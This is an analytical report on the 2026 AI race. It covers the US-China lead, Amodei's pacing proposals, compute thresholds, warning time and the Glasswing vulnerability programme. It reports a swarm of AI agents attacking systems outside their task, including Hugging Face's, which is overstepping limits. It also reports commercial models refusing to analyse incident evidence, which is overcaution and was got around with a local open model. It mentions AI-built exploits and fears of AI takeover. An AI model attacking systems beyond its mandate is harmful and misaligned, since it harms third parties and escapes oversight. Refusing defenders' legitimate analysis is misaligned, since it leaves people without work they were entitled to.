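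How much AI speeds up research depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff claimed, while its compute stays the same. If research output rises with the square root of labour and of compute, the lab gets about 3.5 times as much done. But if every useful idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the lab already uses all its chips, it gets no more done. Ho and Whitfill argue in an essay for Epoch AI that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that the best way to settle it is to run experiments.

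METR found no evidence that compute, data or methods would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests that compute is still very valuable. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. By that measure, the agents are worth about as much as 1.4 times the compute, far less than the tenfold difference in compute between leaders and many followers. But the trades researchers say they would make are only a loose guide to research output, and the agents are improving quickly.

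A compute bottleneck would slow the feedback at every lab, making a sudden runaway less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily help followers. If AI makes good ideas plentiful, chips become more important because the lab that can test the most ideas has a bigger advantage. In the square-root example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good AI researchers would get about a third as much done.

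### What happens if ideas leak

Ideas also pass between labs, and Anthropic appears to take this seriously. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other labs "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive.

In the earlier example, a follower that copied a tenth of the gap each month stayed eight months behind a leader gaining two points a month. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up research.

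| Change | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 8 months |
| The leader's speed doubles | Settles at 36 points | 9 months |
| The leader's speed doubles, and so does the follower's own research | Settles at 32 points | 8 months |
| The leader's speed doubles, and copying becomes half as effective | Settles at 72 points | 18 months |
| The leader's speed keeps rising as its lead grows | 127 points after two years, and still growing | About 7 months after two years |

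The last row shows runaway feedback. Each point of lead adds 0.15 points a month to the leader's speed, more than the 0.1 points that copying adds to the follower's. The score gap grows without limit, but the lag stays below about eight months because the follower also speeds up as it has more to copy.

A lead can therefore be permanent even if the time lag between the leader and its rivals stays short. Under runaway feedback, a government worried about how soon a dangerous capability would spread would still have only months, but a company or army competing directly with the leader would fall further behind every year. Doubling the leader's speed barely changes the lag, while making copying half as effective doubles it. If this is roughly right, secrecy and keeping models unreleased would lengthen the lag more than faster research would.

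The example assumes that a follower can close the same share of the gap by copying, however large the gap becomes. That can't hold forever, because each new method takes time to understand and compute to train with. If a follower could absorb only five points a month, for example, it would fall further behind in both points and months once the leader gained more than five points a month.

### Followers can use AI for research too

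Followers can use AI for research too. If the best open models are four to six months behind, followers can do research with models about as good as the leader's were four to six months earlier. They can also use the leaders' released models, as Zhipu did when it had Claude write and grade training tasks, although Anthropic forbids this.

There is little evidence of how much followers have sped up. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. These figures suggest that other labs have sped up less than Anthropic, as expected if the lab with the best internal models benefits most. But METR says the index may instead have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. The 1.4 figure also combines leaders with followers,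 so it can't show whether Chinese labs are keeping pace.

Some researchers are trying to keep these tools in the open. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several American universities, is building tests in which AI agents try to improve on human recipes for training open models. Each attempt at one of its sample tasks takes about 21,000 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost $31,000 to $63,000 at the rental prices used earlier, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A well-funded follower could pay for many attempts, but a leader with ten times the compute could run ten times as many.

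The agents are also expensive to run. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. A follower that runs its own open model pays much less than list price, but it needs chips for its agents as well as for its experiments and customers. If research comes to depend on running thousands of agents at once, a shortage of chips will limit how many agents a follower can use for research.

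## How much time a lead gives for slowing down

A leader can use its lead to get further ahead, or it can develop more slowly while safety research catches up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the second option "pacing the frontier". He thinks the United States can do this only up to a point, because China would overtake a leader that slowed too much. How much time a lead gives depends on its length and on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

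### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He was worried by the recent speed-up in AI research and by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

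He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that there is now plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it making models behave as intended.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
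2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Competition from China limits the second. Qian quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that aren't slowing "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs chip restrictions and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

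*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law for frontier developers and again calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Its most specific proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block models above certain capability thresholds, which Amodei doesn't specify, unless safety had improved to match.

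Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the pretraining delay because they never saw the original schedule.

### How companies and governments replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, but he saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's Amodei considers antitrust law an obstacle because it can forbid competitors to agree on a slowdown. Others distrusted Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was winning the race it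 wanted to slow and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). China's state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government has agreed to limit how fast its labs develop AI.

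### How long a lead lasts at half speed

A simple calculation shows what a lead is worth. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that leader and follower normally improve at the same speed, and measure the lead in months of progress at that speed. If the normal speed is 1, then:

months until the follower catches up = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

If a leader four months ahead halves its speed while the follower keeps its pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the lead lasts eight months. At the same speeds, an 18-month lead would last three years.

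Now suppose half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, through distillation, published ideas or imitation. When the leader slows to half speed, that half of the follower's progress slows too. The follower's speed falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and the four-month lead lasts 16 months.

| Lead at the start | Share of follower's progress that comes from the leader | Time until the follower catches up | Extra time gained |
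|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | None | 36 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | Half | 16 months | 8 months |

The last column matters most for safety. In eight months at half speed, the leader makes four months of progress, so it gains only the four months by which it falls behind its original schedule. Slowing more gently doesn't change this total. At 90% of normal speed, a four-month lead over an independent follower lasts 40 months, but the leader still ends up only four months behind schedule. Amodei is therefore right that an independent follower limits the total slowdown to the length of the lead. But if the follower gets half its progress from the leader, the limit is twice as long.

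In the sequel, he puts the American lead over Chinese companies at 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, but he wants an extra one to two years. If China's progress didn't depend on American labs, the United States could gain at most one year, and only by using up its whole lead. If half of China's progress came from American labs, the same lead would give 12 to 24 months.

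The same formula applies to the waiting period. Suppose a new model normally arrives every six months, and the wait delays its successor by the full 60 to 90 days. The lab then progresses at 67% to 75% of its normal speed, and a four-month lead over an independent follower lasts 12 to 16 months. The actual slowdown should be smaller, since researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

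Several of these assumptions could be wrong. If Anthropic's pace has recently doubled, as METR estimates, and Chinese labs haven't sped up at all, then halving Anthropic's pace would bring it back to theirs, and its lead wouldn't shrink. A follower might also try harder once it saw a chance to overtake. And the lead may be longer when unreleased models are counted.

A company that slows down alone has much less time to spare, because its closest rivals are American. Amodei calls six weeks a lot because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. 80,000 Hours explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that every week a company waits, its competitors can win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's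 safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A lab two months ahead of its nearest American rival can delay by about two months on its own, however far behind the Chinese labs are.

### When the follower depends on the leader

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American labs. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculated that the top US labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

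How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how it slowed down. If labs held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But capabilities inside the American labs would keep rising, so this wouldn't be pacing. Limiting the compute or AI help that labs use for research would slow the frontier itself and shrink the lead. The loss may be modest, since capability rises slowly with compute. In the earlier worked example, giving up half its compute would set a lab back by only about 2.2 months.

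The 16-month figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a follower can learn as much from a leader just ahead as from one far ahead. In Gan's model of copying, there is less to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the leader normally gains two points a month and is eight points ahead, while each month the follower gains one point from its own research and an eighth of the gap from copying. If the leader slows to one point a month, the gap shrinks to about one point after 16 months, but the follower never fully catches up. It could overtake only by doing more research of its own.

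Amodei made a similar argument in July. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he said that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the frontier but not level with it, and that China couldn't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. This seems to conflict with his fear in September that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. Both could be true if Chinese labs also make real progress of their own, too slowly to beat an American lab at full speed but fast enough to pass one that had nearly stopped. Still, the more Amodei attributes China's short lag to distillation, the less reason he has to fear a moderate slowdown.

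Chip controls and defences against distillation may lengthen the lead, but they also make the follower's remaining progress independent of the leader. In the illustration, a follower that lost the help behind half its progress and couldn't replace it would move at half speed, so the leader could halve its speed indefinitely without its lead shrinking. If the follower eventually found substitutes and returned to full speed, it would no longer slow down when the leader did. The new lead would then have to be eight months to give as much extra time as the old four-month lead.

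If half the follower's progress comes from the leader, cutting the follower off gives the leader more time to slow down only if the lead at least doubles. ChinaTalk's estimates have the lead growing from six or seven months to 13 or 14, almost exactly double, so the United States would be further ahead but have about as much time to slow down as before. It would gain more time if China took years to rebuild its supply of chips, and less if tighter controls made China build its own supply sooner.

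In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the lead in models is the wrong thing to worry about. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore keep up with the Chinese one using a fraction of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

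This is the best argument that labs can slow down and keep their lead, because an advantage in compute doesn't disappear when research slows. But if American labs really do research 1.9 times as fast, they should already be pulling away, and the measured lag shows no lasting trend. Followers most likely make up the difference by learning from the leaders. Parrack takes this seriously, and warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights. Labs aren't on course to protect themselves against a determined state, so they could use some of the extra time to improve their security. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not delay labs much anyway, since OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

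### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel more comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better. If so, Qian argues in December 2026, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

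Qian thinks better measurements of the gap wouldn't settle the matter, because much of the anxiety has other sources. People point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, or to its data, its engineers and its rapid adoption of AI. Someone who worries about all of these can always find one on which China is ahead, but Qian considers most of them irrelevant to who leads at the frontier. For example, extra power stations can't make up for a shortage of chips, and the raw data China collects is of limited use for post-training, which has produced most of the recent gains.

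David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. His estimate falls within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months, but Amodei concludes that there is some time to slow down, while Sacks concludes that there is none. One obvious way to widen the lead is to let AI speed up American research, but Amodei wants to limit that.

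Supporters of a larger lead could answer Qian by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down. A government that wanted an extra 12 months, and still to be six months ahead at the end, would need an 18-month lead over an independent follower. It could promise to start slowing when it reached that lead. Anthropic comes closest to setting a target with its scenario of a 12- to 24-month lead, but it describes that lead as worth having without saying that slowing should begin there.

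There are still good reasons to want a larger lead. Estimates of the gap differ by several months, so a leader that thinks it is four months ahead might be overtaken much sooner than it expects. An error of that size would matter far less with an 18-month lead. A long lead might also help with diplomacy. Anthropic expects it to make Chinese experts easier to engage on safety, and a follower with little hope of catching up has more reason to accept limits that also bind the leader. But a long lead could also make diplomacy harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Global Times' response suggests that the state press, at least, sees a call for restraint as containment when it comes with tighter chip controls.

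Modest rules hardly require a larger lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. If the leader moved at 98% of its normal speed, even a four-month lead over an independent follower would last more than 16 years. Qian's question matters for slowdowns on the scale Amodei has in mind, but competition with China is a poor reason to reject testing and audits.

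### An agreement that doesn't rest on a lead

If both sides slow down equally, the follower doesn't catch up, so the lead no longer limits how much extra time they can gain. Two years at half speed would give both countries an extra year, and a leader that started four months of progress ahead would still be four months of progress ahead at the end.

Most people who want a pause want one that binds everyone. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for an enforced treaty that includes China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would like Amodei to state whether he would support such a pause. It would largely remove the objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so Amodei would have to base any opposition on the benefits of AI and his belief that labs can build it safely. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than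 Amodei suggests. A law that stopped frontier development only in the United States would depend on an agreement even more than pacing does, because a complete halt would use up a four-month lead over an independent follower in four months.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies can't govern risks this large by itself. It wants a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in capability, using arms control methods that can work between rivals who don't trust each other. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

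No such system exists yet. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress also want the United States to start preparing now, so that it could slow down later if the risks turned out to be serious. They think such preparation would have little downside if the fears proved exaggerated.

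A lead would still be useful under an agreement, as insurance against cheating. Suppose both sides promise to run at half speed, but the follower secretly continues at full speed without the leader's help. A leader four months ahead has eight months to find out before the follower catches up, while one 18 months ahead has three years. A shorter lead therefore requires faster and more reliable inspections. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety and "hold the line" on chip exports at the same time, which makes sense as insurance. But China would have to accept limits on its AI from a country that was still trying to keep it behind.

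## Warning time and rules aimed at a few developers

Even if no lab slows down, the gap gives everyone else time to prepare. Once a model that only a few developers have can do something dangerous, governments and companies can expect criminals to have a similar model within months. Some laws also rely on the gap by placing duties on the developers with the largest training runs, because lawmakers expect those developers to build dangerous models first.

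### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called this preparation time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

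Her objection is that any given capability keeps needing less computing power. What takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

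Toner would rather use the delay than try to make it permanent. The buffer starts when experts can clearly see a dangerous capability coming, and ends when it is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the warning time, which starts only when the capability exists:

adaptation buffer = time from clear forecast to first appearance + warning time

If testers see a capability coming three months ahead and open models match it five months after it appears, the buffer is eight months. Toner supports both better forecasting, which lengthens the first part, and holding back new models, which lengthens the second.

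Her suggestions for using the time include helping power and water companies rework their security, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning the recovery from a major attack. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment to guard against engineered diseases. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as sketches.

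Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. The argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview tested the idea in practice. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: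 Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026).

On one test, the head start lasted between four and five months. On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its open-weight GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). When Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability shows a longer lag, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival's open model look alarming. But a cautious defender shouldn't have counted on more than five months.

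Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the warning time well. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had helped it fix 22 security flaws in one release. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 in another. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that AI could end a long-standing advantage for attackers, who can spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders have to find them all. If finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, defenders can fix most of them first.

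Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Firefox. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and has published a running count of what happened to its reports. The May figures come from The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The September figures come from Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

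| Date (2026) | Reported but not yet fixed | Fixed | Share of reports fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May (serious flaws only) | 455 | 75 | 14% |
| Early September | 2,096 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2 | 4,866 | 217 | 4% |

Maintainers had fixed about 40 flaws a month by early September, around the time GLM-5.3's weights were due. At that pace, the reports still open in November would take ten years to clear, and maintainers had since slowed to about 15 fixes in two months. Patrick Garrity, who compiled the later counts for the security company VulnCheck, concludes that Glasswing is overwhelming maintainers.

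These numbers make the effort look worse than it was. The German site KIberblick checked Garrity's criticism against Anthropic's own figures and agrees with only part of it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public count covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Many reports also need no repair. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything it found. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws. Attackers also don't seem to have made much use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified two that attackers had exploited, out of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

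Even so, checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, clearly held defenders back. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, but someone had to check each report first, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. A longer lead would have given maintainers more time, but more people to check and repair flaws would probably have helped more.

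### Attacks built from published fixes

Fixing a security flaw can also help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive the update that contains it. Anyone who understands the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. This used to take expertise that few people had, but Anthropic's *n days* reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

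In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this too. It turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the model needed 12 to 48 hours per release and that the releases dated from September 17 to October 26. Every attack also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying.

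Firefox had benefited from the head start as much as almost any project, yet an open model could attack it six months later. The earlier review had either missed the unpublished flaw or taken place before it existed. Head starts of several months don't solve this problem, because each new fix reveals a flaw that attackers may exploit much sooner than that, before the update reaches users. To be sure of beating the fastest attacks, a developer would have to get each fix to users within about half a day of publishing it. Epoch AI's researchers recommend shortening that interval, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

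### Hidden weaknesses in encryption

The head start may matter more in cryptography, where defenders already have a replacement but need years to install it. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

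Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing a weakness in something people rely on is much riskier, so it makes sense to treat the two cases differently.

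Secrecy may not last long, though. Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, and argued against slowing research. But the US National Security Agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' joint statement suggests that they are continuing, and repeats Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcement may also encourage others to look for such weaknesses, since they now know AI can find them, as the "four-minute mile" effect would predict.

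Some organisations may not switch to post-quantum protection in time. Suppose a follower's model found the same weaknesses a year after the announcement, in December 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have moved their own systems by the middle of that year, and the internet company Cloudflare has brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. But WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the American and British authorities had set a target of early 2031 for everyone, so an organisation that followed the official timetable could be exposed for three years. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, which suggests the switch can go faster.

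No amount of warning can protect some secrets. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New encryption protects future messages, but not the copies adversaries already have.

### Who has to wait when a lab withholds a model

A five-month lag can delay some attackers less than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the delay that each group faces. A state or a well-funded criminal group can steal a model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign alternative, but a small company defending its network often can't. If attackers find a substitute sooner, withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers.

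The model treats each wait as random, with the same chance of success at every moment, so that:

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−t ÷ average wait in years)

With Commey's illustrative inputs, skilled attackers wait just over 12 months on average and ordinary defenders wait about 17. Casual attackers lack the means to look for a substitute, so this comparison treats their wait as indefinite. Releasing the model immediately therefore helps each group by a different amount, measured after one year.

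| Group | Would have a substitute anyway | Has the capability only because of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | About 0% | About 100% |

Release helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers, but it helps casual attackers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many casual attackers there are, how much damage they would do and how well defenders use the model. So release isn't justified just because defenders are slow to acquire the model.

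Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview was a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. In Commey's model, this gives a head start only if the defenders install working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If attackers take A years on average to find a substitute, defenders take D years to install protection, and the window lasts w years:

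chance of a head start = A ÷ (A + D) × (1 − e^(−w÷A − w÷D))

| Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average time to install protection | Chance with a 5-month window | Chance with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over a year | About 5 months | 55% | 70% |
| Just over a year | 2 years | 16% | 26% |
| 3 months | About 5 months | 36% | 38% |
| 3 months | 2 years | 9% | 11% |

Speeding up slow defenders raises the chance from 16% to 55% in a five-month window. More than doubling the window instead raises it only to 26%. When attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer window hardly helps anyone. These inputs are invented, but the comparison fits what happened with Glasswing, where repairs fell behind even while the lead lasted.

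Commey also compares four policies: keeping the AI model under the lab's control, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, lab control in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%. These figures mostly reflect the input ranges that Commey chose. Lab control came out best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a lab would need to measure than for choosing a policy. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers wait.

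The model also assumes that each group finds a substitute independently. An open release like GLM-5.3's breaks that assumption because everyone gets the same AI model on the same day, so the contest depends on who can put it to use faster. In a version that allows for this, Commey finds that immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders can put the AI model to use faster than skilled attackers.

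Restrictions have already hindered one defender. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. Emergency access for known defenders would have helped without making any model public, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

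### How a compute threshold works

Training compute is a convenient way to identify the few large developers a law is aimed at. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a compute threshold exempts universities and small companies that could never afford to train a frontier model.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The same duties apply to developers of open-weight models above this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

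Reaching a given capability takes less compute every year, so models that have it can eventually fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold. The table shows how long the rule would continue to cover models with that capability if methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, or at the rates at either end of its range.

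| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run at the threshold is enough |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months |

After that, a developer could build the same capability without triggering the presumption. Distillation would shorten the time further, and letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it would too, since that takes no extra training.

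DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, even though training V3, the model R1 was built on, took only about a third of the computation set as the European threshold. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

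Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more developers. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about seven million hours to do 10^25 calculations, costing roughly $10 million to $20 million at the rental prices used earlier. That is much less than the $189 million of research compute that Z.ai used in a year outside its final training runs. A rule meant for a few very large developers now covers many companies, while models with the abilities that first worried lawmakers can fall below the threshold.

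Moving the threshold solves only one of these problems at a time. Raising it would spare smaller developers but let more dangerous models through. Lawmakers would have to lower it tenfold each year to keep catching a capability that gets ten times cheaper each year, and eventually it would cover almost everyone. This is Toner's uranium problem, and she concludes that restrictions on compute can work for following the most advanced models but not for keeping a particular capability out of everyone's hands.

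### Why the largest developers still matter

Pilz and colleagues concluded from the performance effect that new capabilities still tend to appear first at the largest developers. They argued that the biggest spenders should therefore test for new dangers and share what they learn.

The events of 2026 mostly support this. Anthropic was the first to withhold a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI rated its Astra model's hacking ability "critical" and at first limited its strongest cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The hidden weaknesses in encryption were also found at these two companies. A rule covering only a few developers would have applied to all three cases.

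Such a rule can make sure that governments learn of a capability when the warning time starts, instead of when an open model appears, though it can't stop the capability from spreading. This works only if developers have to report on models they are still using privately. Both labs found the encryption weaknesses with unreleased models, and a law that applied only at release would have let them decide whether to tell anyone.

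Early warning would fail if a follower found a dangerous ability first. That is more likely just after the field changes its methods, when followers have come closest to the leaders. It would also fail if the ability came from new software built around an existing open model, because no large developer would need to train a new model.

### Rules based on capability

A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, whatever its training cost. Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal rules of this kind. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some trailing labs also respond to what their models can do, although two weeks is only about as long as it takes to patch one serious flaw.

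*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes applying the same principle to open weights, so that developers release a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. It notes that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Europe's voluntary code of practice partly addresses this. It acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor an open model after people download it, and encourages them to focus on safeguards and documentation before release.

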